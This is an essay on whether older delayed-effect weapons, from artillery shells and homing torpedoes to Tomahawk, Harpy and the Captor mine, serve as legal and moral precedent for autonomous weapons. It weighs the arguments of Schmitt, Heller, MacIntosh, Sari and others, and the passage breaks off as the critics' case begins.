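# Delayed-effect weapons as a precedent for autonomous weapons: shells, torpedoes, cruise missiles and fire-and-forget munitions

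## What a weapon still does after a human fires it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations has campaigned to outlaw them. Part of the discussion concerns older weapons. An artillery shell flies for about a minute after its crew fires it, a cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and a sea mine can wait for weeks. In many of these cases, nobody can intervene during that time.

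According to the precedent argument, that history shows that autonomous weapons are nothing new, so anyone who accepts older weapons with a delay between firing and effect must accept autonomous weapons too. Opponents reply that handing over the choice of target is different from delaying the effect.

### Four gaps between the human and the effect

Four gaps can lie between the person who fires a weapon and the harm that follows, and a given weapon may have only some of them. People on both sides often speak as if there were only one.

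Time lag is the interval between the last human input of any kind and the weapon's effect. That input need not be the launch. If an operator sends a missile new coordinates an hour into its flight, the time lag runs from that message.

Loss of recall is the point after which nobody can redirect or abort the weapon. For a bullet, this is the moment of firing. A missile with a working radio link may fly for ninety minutes and can be redirected or aborted until close to the end, so a long flight does not necessarily mean an early loss of recall. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) notes that projectiles beyond recall have been the norm since the sling and the stone. The ability to call one off in mid-flight is a recent development.

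A weapon may also have to select among several objects at the end of its flight. An officer's specific target can be a particular object or a particular group, such as one convoy. If the convoy has twelve trucks and the weapon carries two warheads, sensors and software determine which two trucks the warheads hit.

Finally, some weapons search for objects nobody has yet seen. The person who launches the weapon has no specific target in mind, but supplies an area, a period of time and a target profile. The profile is a sensor pattern, such as a radar signal or heat shape, and the weapon attacks what matches it.

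The rules of war that apply to these gaps place duties on people. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to break the other rules. Nobody can transfer these duties to a machine, according to the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for one of the Geneva meetings. People who fire a weapon they cannot recall therefore have to judge in advance whether its effects will be lawful.

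### Weapons aimed at a place

An unguided howitzer shell is the simplest case. An observer or a sensor reports where the target is, and the gun crew works out a direction, an elevation and a propellant charge that should drop the shell there. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) describes the firing sequence, which takes about 15 milliseconds from primer to muzzle, or perhaps 25 in a large howitzer. The primer ignites the propellant, and the gas pushes the shell up the barrel, where spiral grooves spin it so that it flies steadily. The escaping gas gives the shell a last push, and from then on the shell flies independently of the gun.

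The crew loses the ability to recall a shell about two hundredths of a second after firing it, so anything humans contribute has to come before then. Crews allow for barrel wear, the weight of the shell and the temperature of the propellant, since warm propellant burns faster and throws the shell farther. They cannot correct for the small differences between rounds, so shells aimed at one point land scattered around it. A fuze may set off the explosive on impact, at a preset time or just above the ground, but an ordinary shell cannot distinguish a truck from the field it stands in.

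A 155 mm shell fired to its maximum range probably flies for a little over a minute, long enough for a truck at 50 km/h to drive about 900 metres. General Dynamics' data sheet *155MM M795 HE* (2020) gives a standard American 155 mm shell a range of 22.5 km. For the M777, a towed howitzer of the same calibre, Army.ca Wiki's *M777* lists a muzzle velocity of 827 metres per second and an unassisted range of 24.7 km. For its longest shots, a crew raises the barrel to near 45 degrees, which gives the shell an initial forward speed of about 585 metres per second. At that speed it would cover 24.7 km in 42 seconds, but air resistance slows it and lengthens the flight.

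A land-attack cruise missile such as the American Tomahawk also goes to a place that people have chosen, but it steers all the way. Planners set the target's coordinates and a route, and crews load this data shortly before launch. In flight the missile relies first on inertial navigation. Instruments measure its accelerations and turns, and a computer adds these up to work out how far it has moved from its starting point. The result has small errors at launch, which grow with distance. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, by Irani and Christ, describes the three systems that correct these errors during the flight.

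Satellite positioning is one of these. Another is terrain contour matching, in which an altimeter measures the rise and fall of the land below and a computer matches this profile with stored elevation maps (Mitzel, 2024). The most precise of the three is scene matching. Before the flight, an analyst picks an area with a stable pattern of features, and software reduces a reconnaissance photograph of it to a map of black and white points, each showing whether that spot is brighter or darker than its surroundings. When the missile nears the area, a video camera takes a rapid series of pictures, with a strobe light at night, and the on-board electronics reduce them in the same way. The computer then lays each picture over the map in every possible position and counts the points that agree. The position with the highest count is probably where the missile is.

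A false match would send the missile off course, so the system compares several pictures before making a correction. An early version took three pictures in a row and compared the movement between them with the missile's known speed, height and attitude. If at least two of the three agreed, it used the result; otherwise it made no correction. A later version shifts the scores from successive pictures to allow for the missile's motion and adds them together, so the true position stands out even when no single picture reveals it.

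All this machinery only determines where the missile is. The camera compares the ground with a photograph that may be months old, and it cannot show whether the building at the end of the route still serves the purpose for which planners chose it. In 1994, Irani and Christ called Tomahawk "an autonomously guided strike weapon", which was accurate about its guidance. But "autonomously" then described how the missile finds its way to an aim point set by humans, so the word's use in an old technical article does not show that the missile selected anything.

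Current Tomahawk cruise missiles have a range of 1,600 km, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021). At around 900 km/h, a full-range flight would take about an hour and 45 minutes. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reported a similar time for a Navy ground test in which a missile stayed on its stand and "flew" a mission simulated by software until it reached its target. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Tactical Tomahawk Soars Through Second Contractor Test Flight* describes a real flight of 780 miles under full guidance. For cruise missiles in general, Scharre and Horowitz give a flight time of up to several hours.

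The Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link, so operators no longer lose the ability to redirect the missile early in a long flight. They can switch it to any of 15 stored alternative targets or send it new coordinates, and they can keep it circling while they decide. Microwave Journal's *US Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-Enabled Tomahawk Cruise Missiles in Flight* describes a test in which a missile from the destroyer USS Gridley took a photograph, transmitted it to headquarters and went into a holding pattern. Controllers in Bahrain then sent the missile a new aim point on an island off California, and it dived on that point. The Navy has kept this feature in the newest model, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025). Operators can redirect the missile only while the link works, so an enemy who jams the link can take that ability away.

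There is also a delay before launch, which a satellite link cannot remove. The 9/11 Commission recorded an example from December 1998. American ships in the Arabian Sea could fire Tomahawks within a few hours of receiving target data, and intelligence placed Osama bin Laden in a particular house in Kandahar for one night. Senior officials decided against a strike because they doubted the source and feared heavy civilian losses. Later intelligence appeared to show that he had left before the missiles would have struck. If so, a missile that worked perfectly would have hit the chosen house after the reason for choosing it was gone.

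### Weapons that home on an object

To hit a moving target, a weapon needs a seeker, the sensor and processor with which it finds and follows an object. Seekers differ in what they detect (heat, sound, reflected radar, or a radar's own transmissions), but when a seeker first locks on to an object matters more to the argument about precedent.

Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, locks on to its target before launch. The gunner finds a tank in the thermal sight and frames it with a pair of brackets on the display, and the missile's own infrared seeker locks on to the same image. In flight, the processor compares each new image with earlier ones and steers to keep the tracked shape in the centre. No wire or radio connects the missile to the gunner, who can take cover as soon as it is fired. Soldiers call a guided weapon fire-and-forget if it needs no help from its operator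 after launch. At battlefield ranges the flight lasts less than half a minute. The gunner cannot recall the missile during that time, but saw the object it is tracking before firing.

That procedure fails when the target is beyond the seeker's range. Missiles can then use lock-on after launch, in which the seeker finds its target in flight. Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, works like this. The crew enters the range and bearing of an enemy ship, which may be over the horizon and known only from another ship's or an aircraft's radar. The missile flies low over the sea on inertial navigation with its own radar off. At a preset point the radar switches on and scans ahead, and the missile turns towards a ship it detects. Early versions could fly a little over 120 km at just under the speed of sound, which took about nine minutes.

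The acquisition basket is the area in which a seeker can detect and lock on to an object once the seeker switches on. To hit the right ship, the crew has to make sure that the intended ship is inside the basket when the radar comes on and that other ships are outside it.

The longer the missile takes to arrive, the harder this becomes. If a ship moves at speed *v* and the missile needs time *t* to arrive, the ship can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt* around its last known position, an area of π(*vt*)². A ship at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. After nine minutes it may be some 8 km away in any direction, and the circle measures about 220 square kilometres. The United States once also had an anti-ship Tomahawk, which used an active radar seeker in place of terrain matching. The Center for Strategic and International Studies gives its range as 460 km, roughly half an hour's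 flight at Tomahawk speed. In that time the radius grows to about 28 km and the circle to some 2,400 square kilometres, eleven times as much sea in which to find the intended ship and come across others. Good information about the target's course shrinks the circle. Without it, the area grows with the square of the delay, so a long flight makes it harder to select the right target. Harpoon crews can also fire on a bearing alone, without knowing the distance. The radar then switches on early, and the search area becomes a long corridor.

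Air combat divides the work between human and weapon in the same way. Scharre and Horowitz write that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only radar data, the aircraft's speed and altitude, its response to an electronic identification signal and a sense of the situation. In lock-on-after-launch mode, the missile carries no data on the specific aircraft the pilot intends to hit. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and homes in on an object that fits its parameters. The pilot controls what it hits by choosing the timing and position so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on.

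From this Scharre and Horowitz conclude that such missiles engage only what a person has chosen. They acknowledge that this claim rests on how crews use the weapon, since the seeker itself may recognise only a class of objects. The ICRC's 2016 paper describes many similar missiles and torpedoes as weapons that crews fire into a target area, where sensors and programming take over and autonomously select a specific object. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is based on the crew's intention and the second on what happens inside the basket. They no longer match when the basket contains something the crew did not know about.

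There is more argument than evidence about how much these seekers select targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting in Switzerland, includes a survey by the political scientist Heather Roff of more than 230 missiles and bombs that the five largest arms-exporting countries had in service. Roff suggested that "selection" in current weapons may be better thought of as "detection", because the weapon can only match what its sensors register against a stored library. Some anti-ship missiles could also identify several ships and pick one, apparently by ranking them on criteria set beforehand. Their designers deliberately left the choice among several objects to the missile, and did so before the present debate began.

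Homing began at sea, in the Second World War. The German Zaunkönig, or Wren, of 1943 ran straight for 400 metres after launch, or about half a minute at its speed of roughly 24 knots. Then two hydrophones, or underwater microphones, switched on, and the torpedo steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Its battery could power it for less than eight minutes in all. As Scharre and Horowitz stress, submarine commanders found a ship before firing at it, and the hydrophones corrected the aim. But the hydrophones responded to any propeller noise, including that of the submarine that had fired.

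The American counterpart of the same year went a little further. The Navy called it the Mark 24 mine for secrecy, but it was a torpedo that aircraft dropped on submarines. An aircrew that caught a U-boat diving released the weapon near the swirl the U-boat left. The torpedo sank to a set depth and circled until its four hydrophones picked up propeller noise, then followed the noise at about 12 knots for roughly ten minutes at most. This 1943 weapon therefore searched for its target, though only in a small patch of water and for a submarine the aircrew had seen moments earlier. Even this limited search makes it hard to draw a clear line between homing and hunting.

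Neither of these torpedoes could be called back, but some of their successors can be. Participants in the 2016 expert meeting heard about the Sea Hake, a heavy torpedo that its operator can redirect through a trailing cable, and the lighter MU90, which is fire-and-forget. The MU90's designers limited it instead by programming it not to operate above a certain depth.

### Weapons that divide a group of targets among their warheads

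Sensor-fuzed munitions carry several warheads. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that the gun crew fires, like ordinary shells, at a place where it believes there are armoured vehicles. Above that place, the shell opens and releases two submunitions, which descend separately. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), such a submunition has sensors to detect a target, a device to steady and slow its descent, and a warhead that can defeat armour. SMArt uses a parachute to slow the descent, and BONUS uses small wings. Each submunition spins at an angle as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral about 200 metres across at its widest. If the signal matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, the warhead fires a slug of metal down through the roof, where armour is thinnest. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys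 itself.

The CBU-105, an American air-dropped bomb, applies the idea on a larger scale. It releases ten submunitions, each of which throws out four spinning discs called Skeets. Each Skeet has its own sensors and warhead, so one bomb can attack up to 40 vehicles.

A person chooses the group, and the sensors determine which members of it the warheads strike. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the person must know exactly which group is there, because the flight is very short and the munition cannot search an area several kilometres wide, so it would be wasted if fired on a guess. The argument works well for the risk that a munition will stray to a different target entirely, but less well for the risk to a civilian lorry that happens to be driving past the tanks. Once the lorry is within the spiral, only the quality of the target profile protects it, because nobody looks again in the seconds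 between the opening of the shell and the shot.

### Weapons that search for what nobody has seen

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small, expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area while its sensors search for a target. Its crew launches it towards a region where enemy air-defence radars may be operating. When its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches one in its library, it dives on the source. The crew has chosen the kind of target, the region and, through the fuel supply, how long the search can last. They do not know which radar the Harpy will destroy, or whether it will find one.

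Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with the American HARM, a fast missile that also homes on radar transmissions. HARM covers at most 90 km at more than 1,200 km/h and is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can cover 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which keeps it up for at least 2.7 hours, some 36 times as long. A loitering munition like Harpy need not have a more sophisticated sensor or software than a homing missile. But because it stays up so much longer, its crew can launch it without a particular radar to shoot at, whereas a HARM fired where no known radar is transmitting will most likely run out of fuel and fall.

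That comparison shows a real difference in what the human has to know, but the difference can come from fuel and wings, without any improvement in the machine's ability to tell one thing from another.

Weapons that loiter after launch differ in whether a human still chooses the target. In a test with the USS Gridley, a Block IV Tomahawk circled until people in Bahrain sent it an aim point. Harpy circles until it detects something on the ground that matches its target library. Scharre and Horowitz place Harpy among the weapons whose controllers can neither monitor nor halt the engagement, though Harop, a related Israeli model, can also work under remote control.

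The last type waits for a target instead of flying to one. The American Mark 60 Captor mine, now out of service, was a homing torpedo in a capsule tethered to the seabed. Sailors or aircrews laid it where they expected enemy submarines. Its acoustic sensors picked up passing sounds, which the mine compared with stored submarine signatures. When they matched, the capsule opened and released the torpedo, which homed on the submarine by itself.

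People who lay an ordinary mine do not know which vessel will set it off, but they do know where it will explode. They are less sure where the explosion will be if the mine releases a torpedo, so Scharre and Horowitz class this type closer to a loitering munition than to a traditional mine. The delay is also much longer. According to a speaker at the 2016 expert meeting, some such mines shut down after a set number of weeks and others stay active until the battery runs out, and nobody can communicate with either kind once it is in position. States reduce the risk by telling other states where the mines are. The speaker also assured the meeting that well-developed signature libraries would keep civilian ships safe, but the published summary includes no test results to support this, and another participant noted that civilian traffic and equipment at sea keep increasing.

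The table's times for the shell, Harpoon, Harpy and the 1943 torpedoes are range divided by speed, adjusted for the shell's arc and air resistance. These times are for long shots, and most real shots are shorter.

| Weapon | Who fixes the target, and how narrowly | What the sensor contributes | Time from launch to effect | Recall after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided 155 mm shell | Observer and gun crew choose a place | Nothing about the target; a fuze only times the explosion | About a minute at full range | No |
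| Tomahawk, land attack | Planners choose coordinates | Corrects the missile's own position | Up to about 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes since 2004, while the link works; before that, no |
| Javelin | Gunner chooses an object in the sight | Follows the object it locked on to before launch | Under half a minute | No |
| Harpoon, early versions | Crew chooses a ship from a reported position | Finds a ship inside the acquisition basket | About 9 minutes at full range | No |
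| German Wren torpedo, 1943 | Submarine commander chooses a ship | Steers towards propeller noise after 400 metres | Under 8 minutes | No |
| US Mark 24 torpedo, 1943 | Aircrew chooses a submarine it has just seen | Circles, then follows propeller noise | Up to about 10 minutes | No |
| SMArt 155, BONUS | Gun crew chooses a group of vehicles | Settles which vehicles the two warheads hit | One to two minutes | No |
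| CBU-105 with Skeets | Aircrew chooses a group of vehicles | Settles which vehicles up to 40 warheads hit | Very short; no room for a wide search | No |
| Harpy | Crew chooses a type of radar and a region | Finds a radar that nobody has picked out | Anything up to 2.7 hours or more | No |
| Captor mine | Navy chooses a place and a type of submarine | Detects a submarine, then guides the torpedo to it | Up to weeks, or as long as the battery lasts | No |

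## The case that autonomous weapons continue accepted practice

Captor mines and Harpy drones were in service long before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. For many defenders of autonomous weapons, this history means that the main legal and moral questions already have answers. Their arguments differ in detail, but the precedent argument is strongest in this form:

1. States lawfully use weapons that take effect after the last human input, including weapons that nobody can recall.
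2. What makes such an attack lawful is a reasonable human judgment, at or before launch, about its foreseeable effects.
3. An autonomous weapon leaves that judgment in place, because a person still decides whether to activate it, where, for how long and against what.
4. Autonomous weapons therefore raise no new kind of question. As with a shell or a missile, people need only ask whether a particular use was reasonable.

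Shells, torpedoes and cruise missiles support the first premise. The second premise must mean that a reasonable judgment at launch is legally enough. If the law also requires a later check on the target before impact, a commander could judge well at launch and still not have done all the law requires. The third premise depends on how much a person can know at launch about a target the weapon has not yet found.

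### The commander's order

In a 2012 report, the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt (2013), who taught law at the U.S. Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the report confused two kinds of rule. Some rules ban a weapon outright, as with biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy soldiers. Others govern how people use lawful weapons, such as the rule against shooting civilians with a rifle. Schmitt concluded that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful and that lawyers should judge each system and each use separately.

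*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) illustrates this with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but firing them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a civilian vehicle could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert. Its users would have to be able to confine it to that area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places stay empty of civilians for long.

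Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines are unlikely, for the foreseeable future, to weigh civilian harm against military advantage by themselves, so people must do it in advance. Programmers might, for instance, set a limit of one expected civilian death for each enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in a high-intensity war. The weapon would not fire if its software predicted more deaths than that. The commander must know the limit and decide whether it suits the place and the stage of the war. If it does not, and nobody can adjust it, the commander must not use the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher call the order that sends the weapon into battle "the decisive juncture". They would judge whether the order was reasonable by considering how many features of the surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately it could do so, and how fast those surroundings were changing.

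Lawyers already judge proportionality by what an attacker could reasonably expect, not by what happened. Suppose an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, and it unpredictably kills fifteen. Schmitt and Thurnher say the attacker has not broken the rule, provided five deaths were not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An artillery officer with good reason to think a road is empty is in a similar position if a family drives onto it while the shell is in the air. Defenders of autonomous weapons would apply the same standard to a commander who carefully assessed the situation before activating the weapon, even if the facts changed during its search.

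This protection weakens as the search gets longer. The officer could hardly have foreseen the family's arrival during a one-minute flight, but someone who sends out a weapon for a week can foresee that something in the area will change, even without knowing what. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves conclude that using a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since humans last programmed it. They give the example of a weapon whose settings rely on a study of daily movements in the target area, which may be out of date when the weapon attacks. They also mention the AGM-129A, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, a distance that would take about three and a half hours at the speed of a Tomahawk. In the legal version of the argument, the time lag is therefore one factor in whether an order is reasonable, for both old and new weapons.

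Autonomy can also shorten a delay. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a faster system leaves less time between identifying a target and attacking it, so the target is less likely to move and civilians are less likely to come close. The last look at a Tomahawk's target may have come hours before impact. An autonomous weapon could therefore act on more recent information than the weapon it replaces, although that information would come from a sensor and no person would have seen it.

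Anderson and colleagues, two American law professors and a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, deny that autonomous weapons are "game changers". They argue that critics' worries about malfunction and misuse apply equally to artillery, missiles and aircraft that strike from a distance, which nobody regards as unlawful in themselves. Critics also object that users will not understand how the software reaches its results. Anderson and colleagues answer that operators of complex equipment often know little about how it works inside, and use it lawfully because they know in general what it can and cannot do.

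That answer works for a howitzer, whose crew need not understand the chemistry of propellant because long testing has established where the shell will land. It works less well for software whose behaviour testers cannot predict. Anderson and colleagues concede that machine learning may produce such software, and they expect that in some cases nobody will be able to predict fully what a system will do, or even reconstruct what it did. A commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they are predictable, so the third premise holds for a given weapon only if people have tested it enough, in conditions enough like the battlefield.

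Some lawyers defend the third premise by denying that the machine decides anything. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes Tim McFarland, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and the law and calls such a machine "just an instrument of the will of its developers" and of those who use it, whether or not they could have foreseen its particular behaviour. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* applies the idea to C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells. On this view, the engineers who wrote the software made the targeting decision, and the machine carries it out.

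This may be right about responsibility, but it makes the time lag longer. The engineers may have done their work years before the attack, without knowing where anyone would use the weapon, and the commander, who knows the place, did not write the software. Neither makes the whole judgment, as an artillery officer does about one shell and one road, so the commander has to learn what the engineers built in, as Schmitt and Thurnher require.

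### Weapons that already select and engage targets

Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapons had "left the drawing board". But Chris Jenks, another American lawyer, writes in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016) that armed forces have been using weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention since 1980. The campaign for a ban defines autonomous weapons by that ability, but has not been able to specify which existing systems its ban would cover. Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* reports that Jenks thinks it unrealistic to push for a ban that would make states retire weapons they already have.

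The two accounts differ mainly over defensive systems. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, can detect an incoming missile by features such as its speed and altitude and fire at it automatically. Aegis at sea and Patriot on land can also engage incoming missiles, while a human operator watches and can override them. Schmitt and Thurnher classify supervised systems separately, but write that they differ substantively from fully autonomous weapons only in having a human monitor. The U.S. Department of Defense definition they use also includes supervised systems among autonomous weapons. Jenks is therefore right, under that definition, that autonomous weapons exist.

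They are a narrow set, however. CNAS (2015), an American think tank, told the Geneva talks that at least 30 countries had autonomous weapons, but only defensive ones, supervised by humans and used against attacks too fast for people to handle. Anderson and colleagues add that such systems generally fire at other machines, in places such as the open sea where few civilians are at risk. Accepting that Phalanx may pick out and destroy a missile heading for a ship does not commit a state to accepting a machine that searches a town for fighters.

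The number of precedents also depends on what "select" means. If a weapon selects whatever sets it off, a landmine selects the person who steps on it, and autonomous weapons are very old. Anderson and colleagues set that loose sense aside and write about systems designed to select among possible targets. Defenders who use the loose sense can cite many precedents, but these have little in common with the weapons now under debate. Far fewer old weapons qualify under the strict sense, though those that do are more similar to the debated ones.

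The difficulty persists in recent work. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. That may be a good objection to a proposed ban. But if the definition is too broad because it includes Phalanx or Captor, those weapons are not autonomous weapons, and nobody can cite them to show that states have accepted autonomous weapons for decades.

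Matthew Hipple, a U.S. Navy officer, states the definitional version more bluntly in *Autonomy Whether You Like It or Not* (2015). Hipple observes that HARM seeks out an active radar and that Harpoon seeks targets over the horizon, and infers that "we have already decided that autonomous systems are ethical". These are weak examples, because crews normally fire both missiles at a radar or ship that someone has already picked out. Harpy and Captor would have been better examples. Hipple also compares opposition to autonomy with a medieval pope's ban on crossbows, which failed to stop their spread. If the comparison holds, it suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce, which is a separate matter from whether anyone should use them.

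Jenks also limits the precedent, proposing a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people. A moratorium would be unnecessary if decades of practice had settled the matter for every autonomous weapon. Jenks's position makes more sense as a claim about drafting, that a rule should name the weapons that worry people so that it does not accidentally cover missile defences.

### A moral defence of fire-and-forget

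In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) defends autonomous weapons on moral grounds, as a kind of fire-and-forget weapon. He argues that a human need not always decide just before a weapon kills. Those who disagree value that moment as the last chance to reconsider, but MacIntosh replies that a conscientious person can often tell in advance that reconsidering would do more harm than good.

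The argument starts with an agent who compares actions by their expected moral value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Launching a weapon and leaving it alone will sometimes have the highest expected value. A commander may see the situation more clearly at launch than later, in the confusion of battle. Nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits, so a rule that always required reconsideration at that point would forbid guns. A radio link that lets a commander recall a weapon may also let an enemy take control of it.

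In MacIntosh's view, commanders must still pay attention to new facts. Learning that many more people will die than expected is a reason to call off the attack, but distress that the commander foresaw and allowed for is not. If nobody can recall the weapon but it will take a long time to arrive, its users may even have a duty to warn the people at the target, provided a message can reach them first. MacIntosh argues that if the best guess at launch is that reconsidering would be inappropriate, the difference between a weapon that strikes after seconds and one that strikes after years is "merely one of degree".

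A difference of degree can still reverse the result of MacIntosh's own calculation. Let *p* be the probability that events after launch make the strike wrong, and *L* the harm that a recall would then prevent. Let *q* be the probability that the recall link leads to disaster, for instance because an enemy hijacks it, and *M* the harm that would follow. Other considerations aside, the link is worth having if *pL* is greater than *qM*. For a shell, *p* is small because so little can happen in a minute. For a weapon that waits for weeks, *p* may be large enough that an agent who rightly did without a recall link for the shell should want one. This is consistent with MacIntosh's reasoning, but it means that accepting a short delay does not automatically justify accepting a long one.

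MacIntosh's treatment of landmines fits this reading, because it implies that a long wait is tolerable only if someone has planned for its end. MacIntosh objects to landmines because their users can predict the need to reconsider, at the latest when the fighting ends, yet lay them without any plan for disarming them. Mines that decayed into something harmless, or that their owners could switch off and collect, would be acceptable on this view.

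MacIntosh also points out that commanders routinely leave decisions about killing to subordinates, who apply detailed criteria of their own, so a commander often cannot say in advance who will die, how, or when. If this is acceptable, MacIntosh sees no reason in principle why a commander may not leave such decisions to a well-designed machine. This delegation is a better precedent for autonomous weapons than a cruise missile is, because the commander hands over the choice of target.

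But a subordinate, unlike a weapon, has legal duties. Schmitt and Thurnher note that everyone who takes part in an attack must obey the law, whatever the commander has decided, and must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. If an officer delegates to a weapon instead of a sergeant, there may be nobody with such duties between the order and the victim. An autonomous weapon might still make fewer mistakes than the sergeant, but establishing that would require a comparison of their performance, which the precedent does not provide.

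### What a precedent can show

Suppose a critic accepts the Captor mine but condemns a new submarine-hunting drone because nobody picks out the submarine it sinks. Nobody picks out the submarine that a Captor mine attacks either, so the critic is inconsistent. The critic can fix this by dropping the objection to the drone, extending it to Captor, or finding some other difference between the two, such as the size of the area the drone searches. The precedent does not show which of these is correct, because it does not show that navies were right to lay Captor mines.

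Past practice carries more weight in law than in ethics, because customary international law comes from what states do and accept as law. But even in law, acceptance can lapse. By the end of the Second World War, there were years of precedent for dropping unguided bombs from high altitude. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that many of those bombs would count as indiscriminate today, because accurate weapons have changed what lawyers expect.

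One can also accept the whole history and still want new rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-type munitions as proof that weapons with autonomous functions are decades old, yet it calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity come from the design, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in the field. This bears on the second premise. If it is right, a commander's reasonable judgment at launch depends on work that other people should have done years earlier, and the law may need to cover that work too.

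### Whether a description is enough

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "target" means. If it can mean a description, such as any radar of a certain type within a certain region, the person who activates a Harpy has chosen the target. If it has to mean a particular object, nobody has chosen the target when the Harpy takes off.

The two meanings are easily confused, even in Schmitt's own definitions. Schmitt says that fire-and-forget missiles and fully autonomous weapons "differ qualitatively", and calls the missiles semi-autonomous because they engage "specific targets or categories of targets" that a human selects. A Harpy's crew selects a category of target, so by this wording the Harpy is semi-autonomous too. Since Schmitt also expects autonomous weapons to attack only what meets criteria set in advance, it is hard to say which weapons would still count as fully autonomous.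 If picking a category counts as picking a target, the third premise is true by definition.

Heller offers a more substantial defence, replying to the ICRC's 2018 argument that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which object it will attack, where or when, and so does not apply an intention to each attack. Heller answers that this is true of much ordinary soldiering. Artillery crews lay barrages to fill a space, without aiming at anything in particular. Troops spread "distributed fire" over an area when they do not know the enemy's exact position within it. In "reconnaissance by fire" they shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. A helicopter crew that has picked up a sonar contact can release a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which will pursue any submarine within its range. In all these cases soldiers attack whatever fits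 a description, and Heller concludes that autonomous and older weapons do not differ in the kinds of target they attack.

The comparison can even favour the autonomous weapon. A barrage may hit anything in the area, including an ambulance. An autonomous weapon sent there for the same few minutes should attack only what matches its target profile. But if a civilian lorry happens to match that profile, the weapon will steer towards it, whereas shells falling at random may well miss.

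Heller's argument does not address a limit of its examples. Soldiers who fire on an area accept, as Heller puts it, that anything they strike there is presumed to be a legitimate target. They can responsibly presume this about a wood or a hillside because the place is small and they know something about it. A sonar contact gives a torpedo crew similar grounds. The presumption is much harder to make about the region that a Harpy can search in two or three hours. The old practice supports attacking whatever fits a description, but only in a place that someone has judged and close to the time of that judgment. The Scud case supports the same conclusion, since Schmitt and Thurnher accept imprecise fire into open desert and reject it against a city.

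In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller again defended the article against critics who had found it too optimistic about technology. Heller doubted that the two sides would ever agree about what these weapons could achieve.

The most direct legal challenge to the argument is a more recent University of Exeter working paper, Sari (2026). It divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which individual person or object is the target. Sari argues that, because of the last part, the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will attack and continues until someone or something has identified that target, so a commander cannot complete it when activating an autonomous weapon. If Sari is right, the second premise fails, because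 the law requires more than a reasonable judgment at launch.

Defenders can reply that the duty is only to do what is feasible, and that nothing more is feasible once a shell or torpedo is on its way. They can add that a strict reading of Sari's rule would also prohibit Captor and much unobserved artillery fire, which states have long treated as lawful. But feasibility depends on what else an attacker could have used. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one is available, is expected to harm fewer civilians, and would neither lower the chance of success nor put its operator at significant risk. A commander who can choose between a Harpy and a missile with a working video link therefore cannot rely on what was lawful for First World War gun crews, who had no shell that they could call back.

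## The case that choosing the target is a different kind of act

When planners send a cruise missile against a hangar, they know before launch which building it will destroy if all goes well. A Harpy's crew knows only the type of radar it is meant to destroy and the region where it will search. Critics of the precedent argument say that the crew is delegating the choice of target to the weapon, and that accepting the cruise missile's delay between launch and impact does not commit anyone to accepting this delegation.

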